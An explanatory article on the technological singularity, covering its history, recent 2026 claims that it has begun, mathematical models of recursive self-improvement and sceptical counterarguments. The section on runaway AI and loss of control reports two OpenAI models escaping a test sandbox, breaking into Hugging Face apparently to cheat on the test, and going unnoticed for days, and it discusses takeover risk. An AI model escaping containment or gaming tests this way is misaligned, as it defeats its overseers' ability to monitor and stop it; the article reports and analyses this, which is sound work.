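# The technological singularity: the debate over runaway AI and whether society is prepared

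## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence drives technological change too fast for people to predict or control. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. Physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations for gravity stop making sense. For decades the idea was confined to science fiction and a small number of futurists. It became news in 2026, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, said publicly that the singularity had begun. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which singularity they mean, because the word covers several different claims.

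Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing part or all of the work of building better AI, which then does that work better. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, accelerating rise in ability that recursive self-improvement would produce. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe the singularity as the supposed end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism.

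Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees, and much of the disagreement in 2026 is about degree. Zhang and colleagues adopt the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between a weak form, in which a system gets better at its tasks within a framework that people have fixed, and a strong form, in which it gets better at improving. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form. People in the industry tend to use a more practical test. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in the newsletter *Import AI 458* that the process starts when an AI system is smart enough to develop its own successor. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) sets a slightly higher bar, requiring the AI to do this repeatedly and with minimal human guidance, a standard the industry had not met as of August 2026.

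### Where the idea came from

The earliest well-known use of the word in this sense comes from a tribute that the mathematician Stanisław Ulam published in 1958 to his late friend John von Neumann, one of the designers of the first computers. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as people knew it could not go on (quoted in New Savanna's *Redefining the Coming Singularity*, 2017). In that sentence, von Neumann is talking about technology in general, not thinking machines. Because Ulam was paraphrasing from memory, the word "singularity" may be either man's.

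The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion in 1965, when he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Marcus quotes the passage in full in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones again. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers have quoted the claim about the last invention far more often than the condition attached to it. Good's argument also assumes, without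 saying so, that each improvement does not become so much harder than the one before that the extra intelligence no longer helps.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's mechanism with von Neumann's term. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) quotes a 1983 essay in which Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. According to the newsletter Telling the Future, Vinge wrote a second essay in 1993, in which he expected self-improving machines of superhuman intelligence within thirty years and thought they would end the human era and might cause humanity's physical extinction. No such machine had been built by 2023.

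The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea and changed it considerably. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast human-level AI around 2029 and a singularity around 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects the singularity to be a merger in which people join with the intelligence they have created and multiply their own a billionfold, so the machines do not leave them behind. His confidence rests on the regularity of past technological growth and on his own forecasting record, which he rated 86 percent accurate in 2010. Some independent estimates are much lower.

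### Three claims under one name

By 2007 people were mixing these ideas together. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who had helped develop Good's argument, objected and sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong version.

The school of accelerating change, to which he assigns Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. On this view, people underestimate future change because they expect the coming decades to bring roughly as much as past ones did. In the strong version, change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

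Vinge's event-horizon school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong version adds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as smart. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play at its level. But the strong version overreaches, because a spectator who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win.

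The intelligence explosion is the school of thought associated with Good and Yudkowsky. If intelligence is the source of technology, then technology that raises intelligence can help create technology that raises it further. In the strong version, this feedback works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process produces superintelligence.

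The core claims support one another, but their strong versions conflict, as an example from Yudkowsky shows. Take an engineer who expects computing power per dollar to keep doubling every two years from 2026 until 2099, about 36 doublings and a gain of nearly a hundred billion times. She accepts the strong form of accelerating change. She has to reject the strong event horizon, because she has made a prediction about a world that by then will presumably contain machines smarter than she is. She also has to reject the strong intelligence explosion, because on that view machines that took over chip design would think at the speed of transistors, and the doubling time would not stay at two years. Her position is coherent. She may believe that chips improve only as fast as factories and suppliers can be rebuilt, and that smarter machines will maintain the old rate rather than exceed it.

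Good's argument does not depend on any historical trend. If it is sound, it would hold even if technology had stood still for a thousand years before someone built the first ultraintelligent machine.

### Runaway capability and loss of control

"Runaway AI" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean AI whose abilities grow faster than people can follow, or AI that the people responsible for it can't control. Good's condition that the machine be docile only makes sense if these are different.

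In a hypothetical laboratory, AI systems design a better successor every month, and every successor stops when told to and reports honestly on its work. The staff might no longer understand most of the research. This would be a full intelligence explosion, but anyone with the authority could still halt it. Optimists describe roughly this kind of future.

AI models have already escaped on a small scale without becoming more capable. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two of its models on a cybersecurity task when they got out of their sandbox, a sealed environment for tests. They reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to cheat on the test. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, point out that the model was unchanged afterwards and had learned nothing from the break-in. Brian Jackson,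 an analyst interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), adds that the models were still pursuing a task people had set, and that OpenAI could shut them down. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher interviewed in Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*, noted that the attack went on for several days before OpenAI's staff realised that the models had internet access. Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot correct or stop a system that acts against their wishes, and nobody stopped these models during those days because nobody had noticed what they were doing.

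People can also lose control by handing it to AI, even if no system escapes. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* (November 2026), Altman rejects a gradual handover of control to AI and counts both deliberate and accidental transfers as dangers. A government or company that let AI systems make its decisions, and after some years had no staff who could make them instead, would have lost control even if the systems had never become more intelligent.

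Runaway self-improvement and loss of human control are still likely to occur together. In posts quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, argued that AI that improves itself without limit would become very hard to control, and that controlling something a thousand times smarter than a human would be nearly impossible. The thousand is a figure of speech, but a more capable system can find more ways around a restriction, so control does become harder to keep as ability grows. Losing control would not be automatic, however, because the system would also need some reason to get around the restriction.

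### The claims that it has begun

Altman made the first of the recent announcements in June 2025, in a blog post called *The Gentle Singularity*. It began: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and an event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, from inside which nothing can return. Vinge used the black hole as a metaphor for the end of foresight, but Altman's post is full of forecasts. They include AI systems that work out novel insights in 2026, robots that do useful tasks in the physical world in 2027, and a 2030s in which people still swim in lakes. The 2026 forecast came true, most plainly in September, when OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Altman deserves credit for the forecast, but its success counts against reading the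 post's "event horizon" in Vinge's sense, since people past that horizon should not be able to forecast so well.

He also did not claim that an intelligence explosion was under way. He wrote that AI tools were helping researchers build better AI, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", distinct from a system that rewrites its own code with no human involved. He did offer a usable measure of progress, which was a decade's worth of research done in a year or a month. By that measure, the post would describe an explosion if AI research were running at least ten times as fast as before and AI were causing the increase. The scientists he cited reported being two or three times as productive as before.

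The remaining meaning, accelerating change, fits Altman's post closely. He describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. In this sense, his claim was true in June 2025, but it would also have been true in 1995, because a smooth exponential curve looks this way from every point on it. That gives no reason to call one point the singularity rather than another.

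The second announcement, the famous one, comes from Morse's *Sam Altman* (2026), an interview of just under seventy minutes that the Relentless podcast released on 25 July. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said, about 16 minutes and 46 seconds in according to Küstür (2026), *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*. The fullest quotation, in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, shows that he was answering a question about what drives the heads of technology companies. He gave no definition. He said that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch without much seriousness, that no single event marked the tipping point, and that the curve could still "go one way or another". Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, reported this as a claim that AI had reached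 the threshold of improving itself, which is more than the quoted words contain. They again describe accelerating change, with a strong feeling that a long-awaited moment has arrived, but not a point of no return, since the curve could still go either way.

Musk's claims are bolder, though they are hard to reconcile. In February 2025, by Klainerman's account, he put humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity". On 4 January 2026 he posted on X, "We have entered the Singularity"; the date comes from a personal blog, Pa Rock's Ramble (2026). Electrek (2026) quotes a second post in which he called 2026 the year of the Singularity. By 31 January, according to Fortune (2026), he was calling it "just the very early stages" in response to Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to one another. The agents there were discussing how to automate Android phones, and one claimed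 to have a sister, but these posts are not evidence about whether AI is building better AI.

Musk gave his clearest explanation on the Moonshots podcast that month. According to LaPresse (2026), he called the singularity a point of no return, like an event horizon, at which AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. That is an intelligence explosion with irreversibility added. His evidence was exponential growth from better algorithms, chips and data, but the engineer with her two-year doublings also expects steady exponential growth, so it doesn't show that an explosion is under way. In an explosion, the machines' own work would drive the growth and shorten the time from one generation to the next. In August 2026 people were still choosing the research goals, checking the results and running the computing centres, as Axios reported. A point of no return would also require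 that people be unable to stop. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, replies that they can still switch the systems off and that greed is the main reason they do not. That is a fair answer to Musk, although if nobody is willing to leave the race, it may be hard to tell whether anyone could.

Riemer and Peter raise a different objection, that a language model cannot make itself smarter because its internal settings are frozen once training ends. But this does not rule out runaway improvement. The machine Good described did not rewrite itself either; it designed a better machine. An AI system that did all the work of training its successor would do the same, even if no model changed while it was running. Their stronger point is that such improvement still happened inside projects that people began and directed. Klainerman, a mathematician, likewise wrote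 in October 2026 that AI had improved parts of the machinery under human direction, but that nobody had shown a process that sustains itself.

In May 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used a more careful phrase than Altman's, "the foothills of the singularity", which Ó hÉigeartaigh prefers. Ó hÉigeartaigh defines the singularity as the point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms civilisation in ways people can neither control nor predict. "We aren't there yet," he said, but he acknowledged that AI was already producing breakthroughs in mathematics and new large-scale threats in cybersecurity.

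The gap between those positions narrowed in November. After Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI system Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859, Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports the reply of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that there was still no car able to drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Driving is an odd test of superintelligence, which means far exceeding the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The better objection is that Musk offered one proof in one field, which a human mathematician had helped to find.

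## How AI that improves AI could run away

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion comes down to three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
2. Those machines could design better machines again, and so on.
3. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

Step 1 follows from what Good meant by such a machine. Step 2 has a gap, because a machine that designs better machines than people can may still be unable to design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills this gap in *The Singularity*. He reasons that a machine more intelligent than humans could design something more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to every machine after that.

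This gives a series of increasingly intelligent machines, but not necessarily an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and its successors score 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but none reaches 200. Step 3 therefore requires gains that do not shrink like this, which the earlier steps do not guarantee.

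Chalmers's own reconstruction turns that gap into an explicit premise. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. AI++ is his term for superintelligence. Provided that no "defeater" gets in the way, the argument runs:

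1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So superintelligence will arrive before too long.

Chalmers is cautious about dates, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or simple lack of interest. The definition has to be this narrow because counting anything that prevents superintelligence as a defeater would make the conclusion trivially true. But Chalmers concedes in a footnote that shortages of resources are hard to classify. A machine without enough chips might have a capacity it cannot use, or it might lack the capacity. This ambiguity matters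 because a shortage of chips or of time for experiments is among the most likely things to slow AI research.

Philosophers had mostly argued over the first premise. Chalmers defends it by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the result would be AI. John Searle and Ned Block had objected that such a simulation might have no mind and understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by what a system does. That is the right measure for an intelligence explosion, because an AI that finds a better way to train AI models speeds up research whether or not it understands anything. Good's idea appears in the premise that leads from AI+ to AI++, and whether that premise holds depends on how much each generation of AI can contribute to the next.

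### Once around the loop

A company that has trained an AI model could run many copies of it as researchers looking for better software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), use "software" to mean nearly everything in an AI system except the hardware, including the design of the neural network, the training algorithm, the training data, and the scaffolding, which is the code around a model that lets it use tools or work with other copies. If the copies find an algorithm that does the same work with half the computation, the company can use it to train the next model. On the same chips, it can then run twice as many copies or use the freed computation for a larger, more capable model. Either way, the new generation does more or better research than the old one and starts on the next improvement.

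People can remain part of this loop. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, also points out that there are many such loops, with enormously different lengths. An AI can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds. Developing a better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades.

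The shortest loops already exist, but they tend to stop producing gains. Zhang and colleagues report that Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, stops improving after a few rounds, and that models often make their reasoning worse when they revise it without outside feedback. Ord argues that the gains from scaffolding are limited because it accounts for only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold around an unchanged model will soon use up the available gains. A runaway would therefore probably require the slower loops, in which the models themselves change.

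### The growth equation

The usual way to model the feedback is a single equation:

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A is some measure of the AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes how strongly current ability affects the speed of further progress. Once A has doubled, the next doubling requires twice as large a gain, but progress is 2^r times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

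At r = 1, the two effects cancel, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. A still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. At r = ½, for instance, it grows roughly as the square of time. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last by a constant ratio, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. A then passes every finite level before a definite date, when the curve has a mathematical singularity.

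Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand, and small differences in r change the time they need a great deal:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 42 months | 242 months |
| 1 | the same | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 70 months |

At r = 0.8 the thousandfold gain takes twenty years, and at r = 1.2 it takes less than six. The second doubling takes about 14 months at r = 0.8 and 10 at r = 1.2, a gap that rough measurements could easily miss. After the thousandfold gain at r = 1.2, the infinitely many remaining doublings would take only another 23 months in total. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) give the general rule in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. If growth is at least proportional to ability raised to a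 power above 1, ability becomes infinite by a date that can be calculated in advance. If growth is ability raised to a power of 1 or less, times a multiplier that stays bounded, ability never becomes infinite.

A is hard to define because intelligence in general has no agreed scale, and the choice of scale affects how fast progress appears to be. Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their ratings on the standard Elo scale have risen roughly in a straight line, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, because Elo is essentially the logarithm of those odds. Recent models therefore often use A to measure efficiency, meaning the amount of research labour that a given stock of chips can perform. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

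Ord says this describes a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also spend their time making their successors smarter. Forethought accounts for that by counting a gain in ability as a doubling if it raises research output as much as doubling the number of copies would. But A is still about research. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord doubts that unlimited efficiency alone would make a system excellent at work that is harder to check.

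### Where the exponent comes from

To see why r might be above or below 1, modellers borrow an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for crowding. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles the results. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers get twice as much done. The exponent β, which is above zero, accounts for ideas getting harder to find once the easy ones are taken. The larger β is, the harder each advance makes the next one. With a fixed number of researchers, growth in this model always slows down.

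Automation changes L. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers is the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so L = C·A. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, δ·C^λ is also constant and can be written as k, which gives the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. So r exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, meaning that the extra researchers help more than the harder ideas hurt. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, r is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If β is 1 instead, r is 0.8 and progress slows.

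Forethought uses r for a different quantity, the number of times software doubles whenever the total research ever done on it doubles. In Jones's notation this is λ/β. Both versions of r cross 1 when λ equals β, but their values differ on either side of that point. The accelerating case just given has r = 1.2 in Ord's sense and about 1.33 in Forethought's, so anyone comparing published estimates has to check which definition each one uses.

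### An explosion in software alone

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often point to hardware, because even a brilliant chip designer has to wait for a factory to make the chips. Forethought considers a scenario in which the stock of chips stays constant, and examines whether better software alone could keep AI improving itself at an accelerating pace.

A toy model shows how AI that improves AI could run away. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two AI researchers. Suppose each new doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The next two doublings then need six and eighteen papers, which take the growing workforce 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows because the work grows faster than the number of workers. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the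 last, the next needs three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. Each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite eight months from the start. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up only if each doubling of efficiency needs less than twice the work of the previous one.

Forethought also gives figures for a real laboratory, based on a guess that software first doubles in one month once AI does all the research. One reason to expect something that fast is that training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy, so a company that has just finished training can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. Forethought estimated that number at probably hundreds of thousands for the leading models of early 2025, and expected it to reach many millions within a few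 years. But the first fully automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

If the first doubling takes 30 days and λ/β is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly thirtyfold improvement in a little under a year. If λ/β is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole infinite series would be over in less than three months if nothing intervened. Without crowding, these cases correspond to r = 0.57 and r = 1.67 in the growth equation. Forethought judged from past progress that the true value was probably above 1. A fixed stock of chips might lower it by limiting how many experiments the AI researchers can run.

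A value of exactly 1 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but people could bring it about. Forethought compares this to the COVID pandemic, when many countries kept the virus's reproduction number close to 1 for long periods because governments imposed restrictions when infections rose and dropped them when infections fell. Companies and governments might do the same with AI, restricting it when progress felt alarming and lifting the restrictions when progress felt slow. Growth would then be roughly exponential because of politics, whatever the values of λ and β.

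### Solomonoff's four years

An AI can also become a better researcher by thinking faster. Chalmers separates this "speed explosion" from the intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other, and traces it to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. In its best-known version, computing speed doubles every two years while humans design the computers. AI systems that run on those computers then take over the design work. After two years the computers are twice as fast, so the AI systems also work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes six months, then three, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into the four years after the AI systems take over. Chalmers notes that if each generation were also 10 percent more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence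 would pass every finite level by then.

Ord credits this series to Solomonoff, but Solomonoff's original model was different, and in one way more realistic because it included money. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. A steady budget buys more artificial scientists each year, who push prices down faster, so the same budget then buys still more. For any positive budget, the model's scientific community becomes infinite at a finite date.

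A smaller budget only delays the date at which the equations reach infinity, and the delay is small relative to the cut. If a year's spending would buy, at the starting price, as many artificial scientists as there are human ones, the equations reach infinity in under five years. A tenth of that budget takes about 11 years, and a hundredth takes a little over 21. Solomonoff did not believe the infinity would be real, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid as one gets near them. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold during the 11 years in the second case.

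### Why a true singularity needs ever shorter generations

Ord's paper, published in August 2026, explains where the infinity comes from and why it is unlikely. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if all progress fed back into research at once. Real feedback happens in steps. In audio feedback, for example, sound from a loudspeaker has to travel through the air before a microphone can pick it up again. At a distance of 30 metres, the volume would rise in steps of about a tenth of a second. Steps that short hardly matter, but in AI research a step can last months or years, because a new model contributes nothing until someone has designed and trained it. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time.

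Delays between generations of AI can keep growth finite. Suppose an AI starts at A = 1 and gains A² per year. If the gains arrive continuously, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If they arrive once a year, when the next model is ready, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than three million. That is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite on every date. The same holds for any growth rule if the generation time never falls below some minimum, because only finitely many generations can pass before a given date and each adds a finite amount.

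Ord proves that a feedback loop that runs in steps produces a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up to an infinite one. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time is infinite, so there is no singularity, even if every generation multiplies A by an enormous and growing factor. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, the times add up to about a hundred years. A singularity then follows at the end of them, even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to A.

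A runaway therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the generation time shrinks. In Solomonoff's series the generations shorten fast enough for the series to end at year 4. That also makes the series hard to believe, because its twentieth generation of computers would have to be designed, built and running within two minutes. Software doesn't have to be manufactured, and Forethought expects that better algorithms could shorten training runs. But nobody has described a way of training a new frontier model in an arbitrarily short time, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that one exists.

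A steadily shrinking doubling time is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A can double ever more quickly because each generation brings a larger gain, even if each generation takes as long as the last. Ord imagines a measure of ability that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would rise about three-hundredfold. Someone who knew only the equation dA/dt = k·A^r might conclude that the measure would reach infinity in finite time, but growth that accelerates this way never does.

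The continuous models also leave a little room for growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. If a thousand researchers each work slightly better because they can draw on the work of all the others, progress might be proportional to A·log(A), which produces this kind of growth. Ord found that Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the singularity, preferred this form in 2003 because it avoids infinity, so he did not expect a singularity in the mathematical sense.

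Jafari and colleagues are more hopeful that people could see a runaway coming. They propose that companies use records they already keep to track how steeply the rate of improvement rises with ability, and limit electricity or computing to slow growth when the slope approaches 1. Ord's analysis supports the limits more than the measurement, because whether a curve ends in a singularity depends on its whole future course. A slope below 1 can later steepen, and although a measured slope above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, no finite amount of data can settle whether one will happen. Ord suggests that regulators might also require the leading companies to report their generation times.

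Ord instead expects an explosion in phases. At first, human researchers produce ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time can't fall any further, if each generation still improves A by the same proportion, growth becomes exponential again but much faster. Eventually A nears some ceiling and levels off.

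Suppose that, in the earlier example with r = 1.2, every generation doubles A and takes at least three months. The curve is the same as before for the first ten doublings, up to about month 70. By month 93, when the unrestricted equation reaches infinity, A has doubled only seven or eight more times. It is then roughly 200,000 times its starting value and continues to double every three months.

### Fast enough to be dangerous

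Ord warns against taking comfort from this, because faster progress could be a problem even if the shape of the curve stayed the same. If AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress at the old pace would happen every year. A company that releases two models a year would then put five years of progress into each one. Governments and the public would have little chance to learn from the milder harms of intermediate systems, because there would be hardly any such systems. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would have a lead worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace, which could be enough to decide the race.

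Faster research could also make AI harder to control. If one AI with aims of its own did the research, it could corrupt every later generation, and people would have less time to notice. AI would surely speed up some safety research too, but Ord thinks the work that creates risks would probably gain more than the work that reduces them. Among other things, he expects deliberation inside companies and society's ability to understand what is happening to lag behind.

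Even a fizzle could be hard to cope with. Forethought considers a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes three days and λ/β is 0.9, so progress slows from the start. The first year would still bring about five years' worth of progress at the pace of early 2025, the second about a year and a half's worth, and the third about one year's worth.

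## Why the runaway might stall

In the growth equation, AI research speeds up or slows down depending on how much extra researchers help and how much harder new ideas become to find. Some sceptics dispute the equation's numbers, while others doubt that a single quantity called A describes anything real.

### Harder ideas

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity, the amount of progress that a given amount of research produces. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chips' capacity about every two years. The doublings continued from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold over that time. The industry kept up the pace only by putting in far more labour and money.

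The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), uses this finding to argue against the intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Drug research has followed this pattern. The US regulator approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. If AI research is like this, each generation of AI systems doing the research will be more capable than the last but may progress no faster, because its problems will be harder.

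Thorstad also argues that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs many excellent reasons, and that a curve's fit to past data isn't one of them. A famous model from 1960 fitted world population to a curve of this kind, which implied that population would become infinite by 2026. Population is now a little over eight billion, and the projections Thorstad cites have it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

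The best reply is that the growth equation already includes falling productivity, as β, and progress can still speed up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice the work of the one before. Moore's law meets that condition easily. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, or only about 15 percent per doubling. If AI software behaved like chips, progress would accelerate despite the 18-fold fall in productivity.

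Crops, another of Thorstad's examples, probably fail the test. Agricultural research spending in rich countries rose by more than 60 percent in the twenty years to 1991, a rate at which it doubles in under 30 years. Even at a fast 2 percent a year, yields take 35 years to double. An explosion is therefore possible if AI research resembles chip research but not if it resembles farming, so the evidence that ideas get harder to find does not settle whether one could happen.

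Thorstad is more convincing when he insists that the growth has to last. Many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and most of the others think it already has. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how something similar could happen in AI software. Code that already runs at half the speed the chip allows can be made at most twice as fast. Similarly, if training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient, even if that process ends up needing no computing power. They call the result a growth spurt, a real acceleration that stops once the easy improvements have been made.

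### Scarce computing power and slow experiments

In the simple growth equation, AI labour is the only input to research. But researchers also have to test their ideas, which in AI means training models on chips that the company could have used for something else. Whether a shortage of chips would stop a runaway depends on whether more AI labour can make up for fewer experiments.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other, and complements if it does not. A taxi company with ten cars gains little by hiring a hundred more drivers, so cars and drivers are complements. A farmer who can pull weeds by hand or spray them can use more of one method and less of the other, so labour and weedkiller are substitutes. A number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where a pair of inputs falls. The usual formula for research effort F, with computing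 power K and thinking L counted equally, is

F = (½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each and AI then multiplies the thinking while the chips stay the same. Research effort, as a multiple of its starting level, becomes:

| σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |
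| 1 (the borderline) | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when a runaway in software alone is possible. The answer depends on σ, which measures how easily research labor can substitute for compute. If σ is above 1, λ, the benefit of extra researchers, must exceed β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research goes on. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

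Progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β even after λ is multiplied by the share of thinking in research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts that share at about 0.7, because staff account for around 70 percent of spending on research and development in general. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, progress would accelerate if labour were the only input. But 0.7 times 0.8 is 0.56, which is less than β, so progress slows. The share may be lower in AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a leading model.

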